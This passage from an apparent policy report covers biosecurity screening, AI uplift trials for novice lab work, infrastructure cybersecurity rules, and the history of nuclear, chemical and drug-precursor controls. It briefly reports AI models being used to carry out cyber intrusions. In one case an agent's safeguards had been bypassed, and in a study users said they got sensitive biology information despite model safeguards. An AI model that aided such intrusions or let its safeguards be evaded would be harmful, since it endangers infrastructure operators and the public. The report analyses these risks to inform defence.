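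Licensing would also burden buyers with less money more heavily. A large drug company could hire someone to handle the licences, while a school or a laboratory in a poor country might go without the equipment. Governments do better to require licences only for specialised machines with few buyers, as the Australia Group tries to do.

### Pooling weak signals

Several odd purchases together may justify a closer look, even if each means little alone. For example, a new customer might have no visible connection to biology, give an address that isn't a laboratory and ask a contract laboratory for work that doesn't match the customer's stated business. Each supplier sees only some of these signals. Monrad and colleagues are increasingly hopeful about combining them from across the supply chain, and want better ways to pass them to the police. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* considers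 a narrower version, in which DNA companies or a third party would look for suspicious orders split between suppliers.

An invented example shows what pooling could add. Suppose that suppliers have a million customers, ten of whom are dangerous. Three suppliers each look for a different warning sign, which appears in 60% of dangerous customers and 2% of harmless ones. If the signs are independent of each other, the results are:

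| Rule for starting an inquiry | Dangerous customers found | Harmless customers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 6 of 10 | 20,000 |
| At least two of three signs | 6 or 7 of 10 | about 1,200 |
| All three signs | about 2 of 10 | about 8 |

Requiring two signs finds slightly more dangerous customers than relying on one, with about a seventeenth as many false alarms. Even so, more than 99% of the people it flags are harmless. If each check took 16 minutes, about as long as the human screeners needed in the study by Acelas and colleagues, checking everyone flagged would take over 5,000 hours with one sign and about 300 with two. A police inquiry would take much longer than such a check.

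These figures are optimistic because real warning signs aren't independent. A small start-up may have no publications, a new address and a sudden need for many kinds of equipment, all for the innocent reason that it is new. Foreign students and amateur scientists could also trigger several signs. A pooled system could lead to repeated investigations of the people who already find it hardest to buy supplies.

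The other major drawback of pooling is the loss of privacy. A company's purchases can reveal which drug it is developing long before it applies for a patent, and a central database of sensitive research would attract spies and thieves. Suppliers could reduce the danger by sharing coded warnings instead of full orders, deleting old warnings and revealing a customer's name only when several warnings match. They would also need a way for customers to correct mistakes. These precautions add expense, and including every centrifuge sale would mostly add false alarms, so pooling makes most sense for a few informative sources, such as DNA companies and contract laboratories.

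### Can AI teach a beginner laboratory skills?

These controls matter more if AI can help untrained people do the physical work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. But answering a question about a failed experiment is much easier than making the experiment work.

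AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. About 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical ones, and involved no laboratory work.

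The best evidence about laboratory work is still the Active Site trial of summer 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 novices a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could also use leading AI models, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The main test was whether they could complete three tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

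Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

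One explanation is that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through hands-on practice. This fits with participants in both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. For example, the models recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them.

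A model's bad advice is easier to correct than a beginner's poor laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate answers, so a repeat of the trial might produce a different result. But more accurate answers don't prove that a beginner could follow them in the laboratory, and only another trial can settle that. Until then, regulators shouldn't treat the 2025 result as proof that lack of skill will stop beginners.

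The trial also made one part of the task artificially easy by giving participants a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Nine novices completed the main tasks, five of them without AI. Lack of skill stopped most participants but not all, which strengthens the case for checking who can obtain DNA, pathogens and laboratory services.

Those checks matter even more for trained biologists than for beginners. Trained biologists may already have the skills and access to an employer's laboratory, so limits on access to dangerous material are one of the few barriers left.

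## Protecting power, water, hospitals and networks from attack

Attacking a power company over the internet requires no DNA or laboratory and very few chips. Governments can regulate the targets instead, by requiring the organisations that run power grids, waterworks, hospitals and phone networks to withstand attacks by people or AI models. These rules still apply when the attacker uses an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, which is one reason some people prefer this approach to regulating models.

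### What operators have to do

A small waterworks might take water from a river, add chlorine and pump it to 10,000 homes. Its operational technology includes the controllers that run the pumps and set the chlorine dose. To protect the plant, the operator first lists every device, the software it runs and what it connects to, because utilities have often added equipment over decades and a contractor's forgotten modem may still give outsiders a way in.

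The operator then separates the office network from the operational technology. Office staff open emails from strangers, so an intruder will probably get into their network eventually. If the two networks connect only at a few guarded points, the intruder may steal the billing records without reaching the pumps. Separation doesn't always keep a service running, though. In 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for about five days because it feared the attack would spread.

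Deadlines for fixing security flaws limit how long attackers can exploit them. US federal agencies, for example, have usually had two or three weeks to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A waterworks can't restart a pump controller whenever it likes, so it may have to isolate the device until it can install the fix at the next planned shutdown. If the operator must also report attacks, the authorities can warn other operators with the same equipment.

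Manual fallback means staff can run a water plant without its computers by turning valves and testing the water themselves. Hospitals can fall back on paper. After criminals attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals cancelled appointments and took notes by hand, and the service needed about four months to restore all its computers. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged infrastructure operators to plan how to keep operating during an attack. Such plans depend on having enough staff who have practised them.

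The last measure is a physical interlock, which prevents a dangerous condition whatever the software commands. The waterworks could install a chlorine pump that is too small to deliver a harmful dose, or a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Unlike a spring, a safety system that runs on software can be reprogrammed by an intruder, so it gives weaker protection. In 2017 intruders got into the computerised safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt.

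### The 2015 blackout in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They had spent months in the companies' office networks before reaching the control systems. They then opened circuit breakers remotely while staff watched on their screens, and disabled some of the equipment that staff could have used to close them again. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

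Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. Parts of the control systems stayed out of use for months.

Better separation of the networks and a second proof of identity for anyone connecting remotely would probably have helped most. The attackers reached the controls with employees' login details, so faster software fixes might have made little difference. An interlock wouldn't have prevented the blackout, because interlocks protect people and machines from damage, and opening a breaker is a normal and safe command. Manual fallback did limit the harm. A company with fewer field engineers, or with substations that nobody could operate by hand, would have taken longer to recover.

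### American standards for the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover the security of the high-voltage grid. They become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC sorts computer systems into high, medium and low impact according to how much damage their failure could do, and most are in the low tier, which has the fewest requirements.

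This tiered approach works badly against an attacker who can hit many small sites at once. A power plant of less than 1,500 megawatts usually counts as low impact. But shutting down ten 300-megawatt plants together would remove 3,000 megawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. AI could make such an attack more practical, because an attacker can run one copy of a model for each site.

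In March 2026 FERC approved stronger rules for the low tier. *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) requires utilities to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications entering or leaving a site. The first two requirements address the weakness the attackers used in Ukraine.

Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the standard was incomplete. Haddad objected that it would require utilities to detect intruders but create no new duty to respond to them. He cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that hid inside American infrastructure networks. FERC replied that utilities already needed incident response plans and that NERC was working on better guidance. This answer is reasonable for a large utility with a security team, but a small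 one may have nobody there to investigate when an alarm goes off.

The standards also leave most local distribution to the states, since they generally cover only equipment at 100 kilovolts or above. One of the Ukrainian companies lost 30 substations, 23 of which ran at 35 kilovolts, so a similar attack in the United States could fall largely outside the federal standards. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC warned in its January 2026 roadmap that even on the high-voltage grid, "a growing portion of operational technology" lies outside the medium and high tiers. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC's auditors found new generators running before their owners had registered them.

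New requirements also take years to phase in. In August 2026 FERC approved a standard for monitoring activity inside grid networks, which could reveal an intruder who has got past the outer defences. According to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, monitoring duties begin at the most important sites in October 2028, and the last take effect in October 2031. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so attackers could get several new generations of AI before utilities finish installing the monitors.

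The US government has also become more concerned about who makes grid equipment. An executive order of August 26, 2026 declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the grid. The order covers equipment at 69 kilovolts and above, as well as software and suppliers' remote access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*. This may reduce the risk of hidden weaknesses in new equipment, but it doesn't address ordinary flaws in American products.

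### Reporting attacks to the government

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, would require American infrastructure organisations to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The rule was still under White House review on November 10, 2026, and until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

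Quick reporting is useful because attackers often reuse a successful method. If one waterworks reports an intrusion, CISA can warn others with the same controller the next day. But operators can report only the attacks they notice. NERC told FERC that it received one report of a qualifying incident under one of its grid standards in 2025, according to RTO Insider. The low count could mean that serious intrusions into the grid are rare, that the standard's definition of a qualifying incident is narrow, or that utilities are missing intrusions.

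Reporting also takes time from the people trying to contain the attack. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A single form that all the agencies accept would remove much of this burden without losing the information.

Operators also exchange warnings. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading infrastructure associations asked Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for another ten years. The law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats.

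CISA needs staff to use all these reports. The agency was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

### European and British rules

The European Union has one law for operators and another for manufacturers. *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the law for operators, the NIS2 Directive, covers 18 critical sectors, including health, energy and transport. The directive requires organisations to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and makes senior managers accountable. The most important organisations face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

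A directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had to pass by October 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for failing to do so, according to The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026). Ireland, whose hospitals were badly hit by a cyberattack in 2021, faces a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026).

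The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software and connected devices, wherever they are based. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively using. Most other requirements, including secure design, apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The law addresses a problem that operators can't solve alone, since a hospital can't fix a scanner's software if the manufacturer never produces a patch.

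The UK has had security rules for essential services since 2018, and its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to large data centres and to outside IT companies with deep access to their customers' systems. It would also cover companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, according to a Lords debate published by Westminster Brief. An intruder at one of those companies could switch many thousands of appliances on or off at once. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) says organisations would have to send a first report of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Some would also have to warn affected customers, who might mistake a genuine request to change a password for a scam.

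A House of Lords committee called the bill's scope limited and asked for better-funded regulators, and others have noted that it leaves out most of the public sector (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). In July, members of Parliament complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). The government responded in October with an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The complaint about scope seems more serious, because a public body outside the law may not have to build defences at all, whereas a hospital's defences don't need to mention AI to work against it.

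| Rules | Who must act | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of the US high-voltage grid | In force, with new monitoring duties arriving from 2028 to 2031 |
| CIRCIA | US infrastructure organisations | Final rule under White House review in November |
| NIS2 | Organisations in 18 sectors in the EU | National laws overdue in at least four countries |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 |
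| UK bill | Essential services, large data centres and IT providers | Not yet law, due back in the Lords on December 7 |

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work. Earlier that year a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms.

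By November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine had reported a two-week attack on a European telecoms company by an AI agent whose safeguards someone had bypassed. These cases are good evidence that AI can do much of a hacker's work, but weaker evidence that it can cause blackouts, because controlling a substation requires knowledge of unusual equipment that stealing data from an office network does not.

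### Finding flaws faster than operators can fix them

AI has become very good at finding mistakes in software. Over two weeks in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of them had not yet been fixed.

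Operators were already slow to fix security flaws when people did most of the work of finding them. For its 2025 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon studied flaws in devices at the edge of organisations' networks, such as those that staff use to connect from home. Organisations completely fixed only about 54% of these flaws over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Google's security company Mandiant had estimated that in 2023 attackers took an average of five days to start using a newly disclosed flaw. The two figures cover different flaws, but together they suggest that a typical operator was exposed for about four weeks.

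Discovering more flaws adds to the backlog of unfixed ones, even if each fix takes no longer than before. Suppose a hospital's suppliers announce 30 serious flaws a month and its staff can fix 20. After a year, 120 are still waiting. The hospital can cope if it knows which flaws an outsider could reach and fixes those first, so an inventory and well-separated networks become more valuable as the number of flaws grows.

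Old equipment is harder to protect. A controller in a power station or waterworks may run for 20 or 30 years, long after its manufacturer has stopped supporting it. It may be unable to encrypt messages or check a password properly. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) addresses a proposed exception for systems that can't meet a requirement. FERC told NERC to oversee the alternative protections utilities use in those cases. Some flexibility is unavoidable, but without supervision a utility could use the age of its equipment as an excuse for leaving it unprotected.

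### Small utilities and their customers

A small waterworks may have no full-time IT employee or security specialist. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements of the drinking water law, and that some still used default passwords. In 2023 the agency had tried to make states check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, but it withdrew the rule that October after three states and two water industry groups sued.

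Improving access controls can be fairly cheap. FERC estimates that its March 2026 standard will cost each of 406 small organisations about $34,000, with $19,000 to make the changes and $15,000 in paperwork over three years. A utility with 10,000 customers could recover that through a one-time charge of about $3.40 per customer.

Security staff are expensive for small utilities. If a specialist costs $150,000 a year, a utility with 10,000 customers would need $15 a year from each, and one with 1,000 customers would need $150. Replacing old controllers could add far more to bills. Small utilities could share a specialist or a monitoring centre, but someone would have to organise it. Haddad asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to support a federal task force for small utilities, but it declined because the request was outside the scope of the decision it was making.

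### Do defenders gain more from AI?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and they have some advantages over attackers. A software company can give an AI its private source code and years of records about past mistakes, which an outside attacker usually lacks. Once the company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. Defenders may also get the best models first, because developers can offer them to trusted companies before releasing them to everyone.

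The best evidence for this view comes from work that combines finding flaws with fixing them. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated security systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and correctly fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Mozilla released fixes within weeks for most of the 22 flaws that Claude had found in Firefox.

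Until users install a fix, it can give attackers a clue to the flaw, as it did in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Firefox can update itself on most computers within days, while a waterworks may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install a fix. AI therefore probably helps defenders most where software updates quickly, as in browsers and cloud services, and attackers most where equipment is old.

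The safest course for power, water and hospitals is to assume that some flaws will go unfixed and some intruders will get in. Separation, manual fallback and interlocks limit the damage even when nobody knows which flaw the intruder used. AI can help a small utility interpret its alarms, but an AI that controls the pumps would be another system an intruder could take over, so it should not be able to override the interlocks either.

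### Clean air and wastewater monitoring

Buildings can also become harder targets for disease. Ventilation brings in outdoor air, filters remove airborne particles and ultraviolet lamps inactivate germs. In a simple model of a room with well-mixed air:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

Doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the dose each person breathes in. If someone had a 40% chance of catching a disease during a long meeting, doubling the clean air would cut that to about 23%, and quadrupling it would cut it to about 12%. Cleaner air works against both natural and engineered germs, including ones nobody has identified, but it does less for people sitting face to face and nothing against diseases that spread through food or insects. Building owners pay for the equipment and electricity, though they may recover some of the cost through fewer sick days.

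Wastewater monitoring can reveal an outbreak before many people seek medical help, because infected people often shed a pathogen's genetic material into the sewers. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, although doctors had seen no cases of paralysis, and the health service offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine. A test for one virus will miss others. Laboratories can look for them by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, but this costs more and may still miss a rare pathogen. A polio vaccine already existed, but officials who found a new pathogen would have to rely on measures such as masks, isolation and clean air until researchers developed a vaccine for it.

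## What material controls achieved for nuclear weapons, chemicals and drugs

The United States began restricting AI chips only in 2022, and most countries still don't require DNA companies to screen orders, so nobody knows how well these controls work over decades. Governments have controlled nuclear material, chemicals and drug ingredients for much longer. Nuclear controls have probably slowed the spread of weapons. US action against methamphetamine ingredients in 1995 had a large effect, but most of that effect disappeared within eighteen months.

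### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the operator's records, and leave seals and cameras to watch it between visits. For each site they calculate:

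material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and ends with 597 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. People often mistake these figures for the minimum a bomb requires, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, but the figures also allow for material lost during manufacturing. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely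 Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut both figures to about an eighth, which would require much more exact measurements.

Plutonium is hard to measure precisely enough at the largest plants. If 8,000 kg passes through a plant each year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors reduce this problem by checking the material balance more often and by also using cameras and seals.

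### What inspectors caught and missed

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium in several ways. Some of this work had taken place at a site the IAEA already inspected, in buildings its inspectors had no right to enter. Correct accounts for declared material therefore did not rule out a weapons programme, even at the same site. Iraq had also begun a plan to seize reactor fuel under IAEA supervision, but the war interrupted it.

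In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test for traces of undeclared work. Inspections in Iraq became much more reliable once inspectors had wider access. In early 2003 inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and American investigators reached the same conclusion after the invasion.

In 1992, IAEA inspectors caught North Korea lying about its plutonium production, but they had no power to make it stop. North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but the inspectors' samples suggested several batches over several years. It then refused to let them into two suspected waste stores. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. It expelled them in December 2002, left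 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, ran a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs and equipment for enriching uranium. The IAEA kept accounts of nuclear material but not of the machines that process it, so its accounts did not show the trade. Export controls missed much of it too, because the network used middlemen in several countries and many of the parts resembled ordinary engineering products. A Malaysian company that made some of the parts said it hadn't known what they were for. American and British intelligence agencies exposed the network, which led to the seizure of a shipment bound for Libya in October 2003.

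Safeguards also leave some material out. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA could vouch only for the items it supervised. All three countries are widely understood to have nuclear weapons, which they made with material the IAEA did not supervise.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Material controls aren't the only reason, because some countries relied on an ally's weapons or decided they were better off without a bomb. But making the material for a bomb takes large facilities and years of work, which gives other governments time to notice and respond. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear bomb.

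### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemicals are harder to control because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make medicines, plastics or pesticides. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | What it covers | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons such as sarin, and chemicals with almost no other use | A country may hold at most one tonne, for research, medicine or defence |
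| 2 | Chemicals with some lawful uses, usually in modest amounts | Factories declare larger quantities and accept inspections |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses on a large scale | Factories declare larger quantities and accept less intensive inspections |

Each year governments declare the relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors compare a factory's equipment and records with the declaration and may take samples. Before the COVID-19 pandemic they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, when roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate an average site would be inspected about once in twenty years, so inspections work mainly by deterrence. A member can also demand an inspection of any suspicious site in another member country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

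The Chemical Weapons Convention's clearest success is the destruction of existing weapons. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

Syria shows how a government can get around the treaty. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and had also carried out attacks with a common industrial chemical that is not on the treaty's schedules. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but inspectors can't keep track of one that factories and waterworks use every day.

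The schedules can also lag behind new weapons. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family the schedules didn't list. Members agreed to add such agents about twenty months later.

There is little evidence on whether the treaty prevents terrorism. Before its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought ingredients through companies it controlled. No terrorist group has carried out a comparable nerve-agent attack on a city since, but such attacks were also extremely rare before the treaty took effect in 1997, and few groups have had Aum's money and trained chemists.

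### Ingredients for home-made explosives

The European Union restricts sales to the public of certain chemicals that people can use to make explosives. Some countries ban these sales, while others let people apply for a licence. Businesses must report suspicious purchases, thefts and disappearances to the authorities.

The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green in London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. All of them happened after EU rules on these chemicals took effect in 2014. The European Union (2019) later tightened the rules, acknowledging that existing controls "have not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". In November 2025 the Commission was still evaluating the stricter rules.

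It may never be possible to show how many attacks the rules prevented. Suppose that terrorists carry out one such attack a year on average and a new rule halves the risk. Over five years, Europe would expect two or three attacks instead of five. But even if the rule did nothing, there would be about a one in eight chance of two or fewer. Stopped plots are also harder to count than attacks, because the police rarely publish details of a plot they stopped because a shopkeeper reported a customer.

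The effect of DNA screening is even harder to measure, because there is no known attack with synthetic DNA to use as a baseline. Tests with simulated orders can measure whether companies catch dangerous requests, but not how many attacks screening prevents.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine ingredients

Drug markets provide better evidence because they are large and continuously produce data on prices, arrests and hospital visits. In the early 1990s most American methamphetamine was made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, both common in cold medicines. Criminals could make the drug in a makeshift laboratory but couldn't easily make these ingredients. PBS reported that only nine factories in the world produced them in bulk.

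In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationwide. Tighter federal rules on ephedrine took effect that August. FRONTLINE's *The Meth Epidemic* describes how American authorities also disrupted the trade by persuading foreign manufacturers to stop supplying a Mexican cartel, which had bought 170 tons of ephedrine from Indian companies in 18 months.

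Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next. They compared drug prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the disruption, much of it with data from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Other measures also fell sharply:

| Measure | Fall |
|---|---|
| Hospital admissions involving amphetamines | 50% |
| Admissions for drug treatment | 35% |
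| Methamphetamine use among people under arrest | 55% |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | 50% |

Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

The total benefit depends on both an effect's peak size and how long it lasts. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) had already made this point about earlier research in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered at a steady rate over eighteen months, the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a considerable benefit from closing a few sources of supply, but it would be too little to justify a permanent rule that burdened millions of cold sufferers.

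Reuter and Caulkins also cited another price series, which showed no increase in 1995, though its quarterly figures could have blurred a short rise. Other figures in their article suggest that use fell. For example, the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine dropped from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. The fall in use therefore seems more certain than the tripling of the price.

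A later study, *Identifying Demand Responses to Illegal Drug Supply Interdictions* (Cunningham and Finlay, 2016), also found that the effect was brief, with prices adjusted for purity returning to normal within 6 to 12 months of a disruption. Cunningham and Finlay estimated that a 10% price rise reduced hospital admissions by less than 3%. At that rate, a tripled price would cut admissions by about a quarter, which is half of the fall in 1995. Weaker drugs and shortages may explain the rest.

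### Later controls on shops and wholesalers

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how four federal laws between 1988 and 2000 each led illegal drug producers to switch to products that were still unregulated. According to FRONTLINE, the DEA proposed controls on shop sales of cold medicines in the mid-1980s, but the pharmaceutical industry opposed them and won an exemption.

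Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that can be used to make methamphetamine. They limited how much people could buy, and most required customers to show identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a new law with states that didn't yet have one, which is a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, and having fewer toxic laboratories in people's homes was a real benefit. But the researchers found no change in price, use or drug arrests, apparently because users switched to supplies from elsewhere, including Mexico.

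Controls on large suppliers seem to have worked better than rules on shop sales. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviewed twelve studies by a team led by James K. Cunningham. Four federal rules on shop sales had little or no effect. But after Mexico closed one company suspected of illegal imports in 2007, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico. A nationwide ban the next year had much less effect, perhaps because the most important supplier was already gone.

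Some of the twelve studies found effects that lasted up to eight years, far longer than in 1995. Giommoni finds the results for American methamphetamine rules in the 1990s convincing but doubts several others. For example, one study credited a US chemical rule with an immediate fall in cocaine supplies, although cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to American streets. Colombia had also changed its drug strategy at about the same time.

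The long-term record is discouraging. Moore and Pacula (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Illicit Drug Epidemics*, report that police found far fewer laboratories after 2004, but methamphetamine abuse kept growing after 2015 and again rivalled its early-2000s level. More recently, American agents seized over 300,000 kg of ingredients from two ships sailing from China to Mexico, according to The Center Square's *'Operation Hydra' nets largest meth seizure in US history*. That is nearly twice as much as the cartel bought in 18 months in the early 1990s, although the ingredients are different.

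### Why some controls last longer than others

Controls last longer when people can't find a substitute. A nuclear bomb needs one of very few materials, and the amount required doesn't shrink much from year to year. Methamphetamine producers, by contrast, found new ingredients and new sources. AI chips are closer to the drug case, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. This supports the physicist Steven Koonin's claim that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. Synthetic DNA is somewhere in between. An attacker might be able to get some pathogens from nature or a laboratory instead of ordering DNA, but those routes have their own obstacles. A lone attacker also lacks the steady income that lets a drug cartel pay for new sources.

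The number of makers also matters. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, credited the success of 1995 to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than the supply of ephedrine was, since most of these chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. That should make chip controls last until China can make enough good chips of its own. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, so closing one or two would achieve little, and governments need most of them to screen orders.

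Illegal purchases are harder to detect when the lawful trade is large. Few organisations hold separated plutonium, so an unexplained shipment stands out, but millions of people buy cold medicine, so a drug maker's purchase is hard to spot. The trade in AI chips is already large enough to hide a lot of smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals only about 4% of the world's stock. DNA companies also handle a huge number of harmless orders, but they can at least use software to check the sequence in each one.

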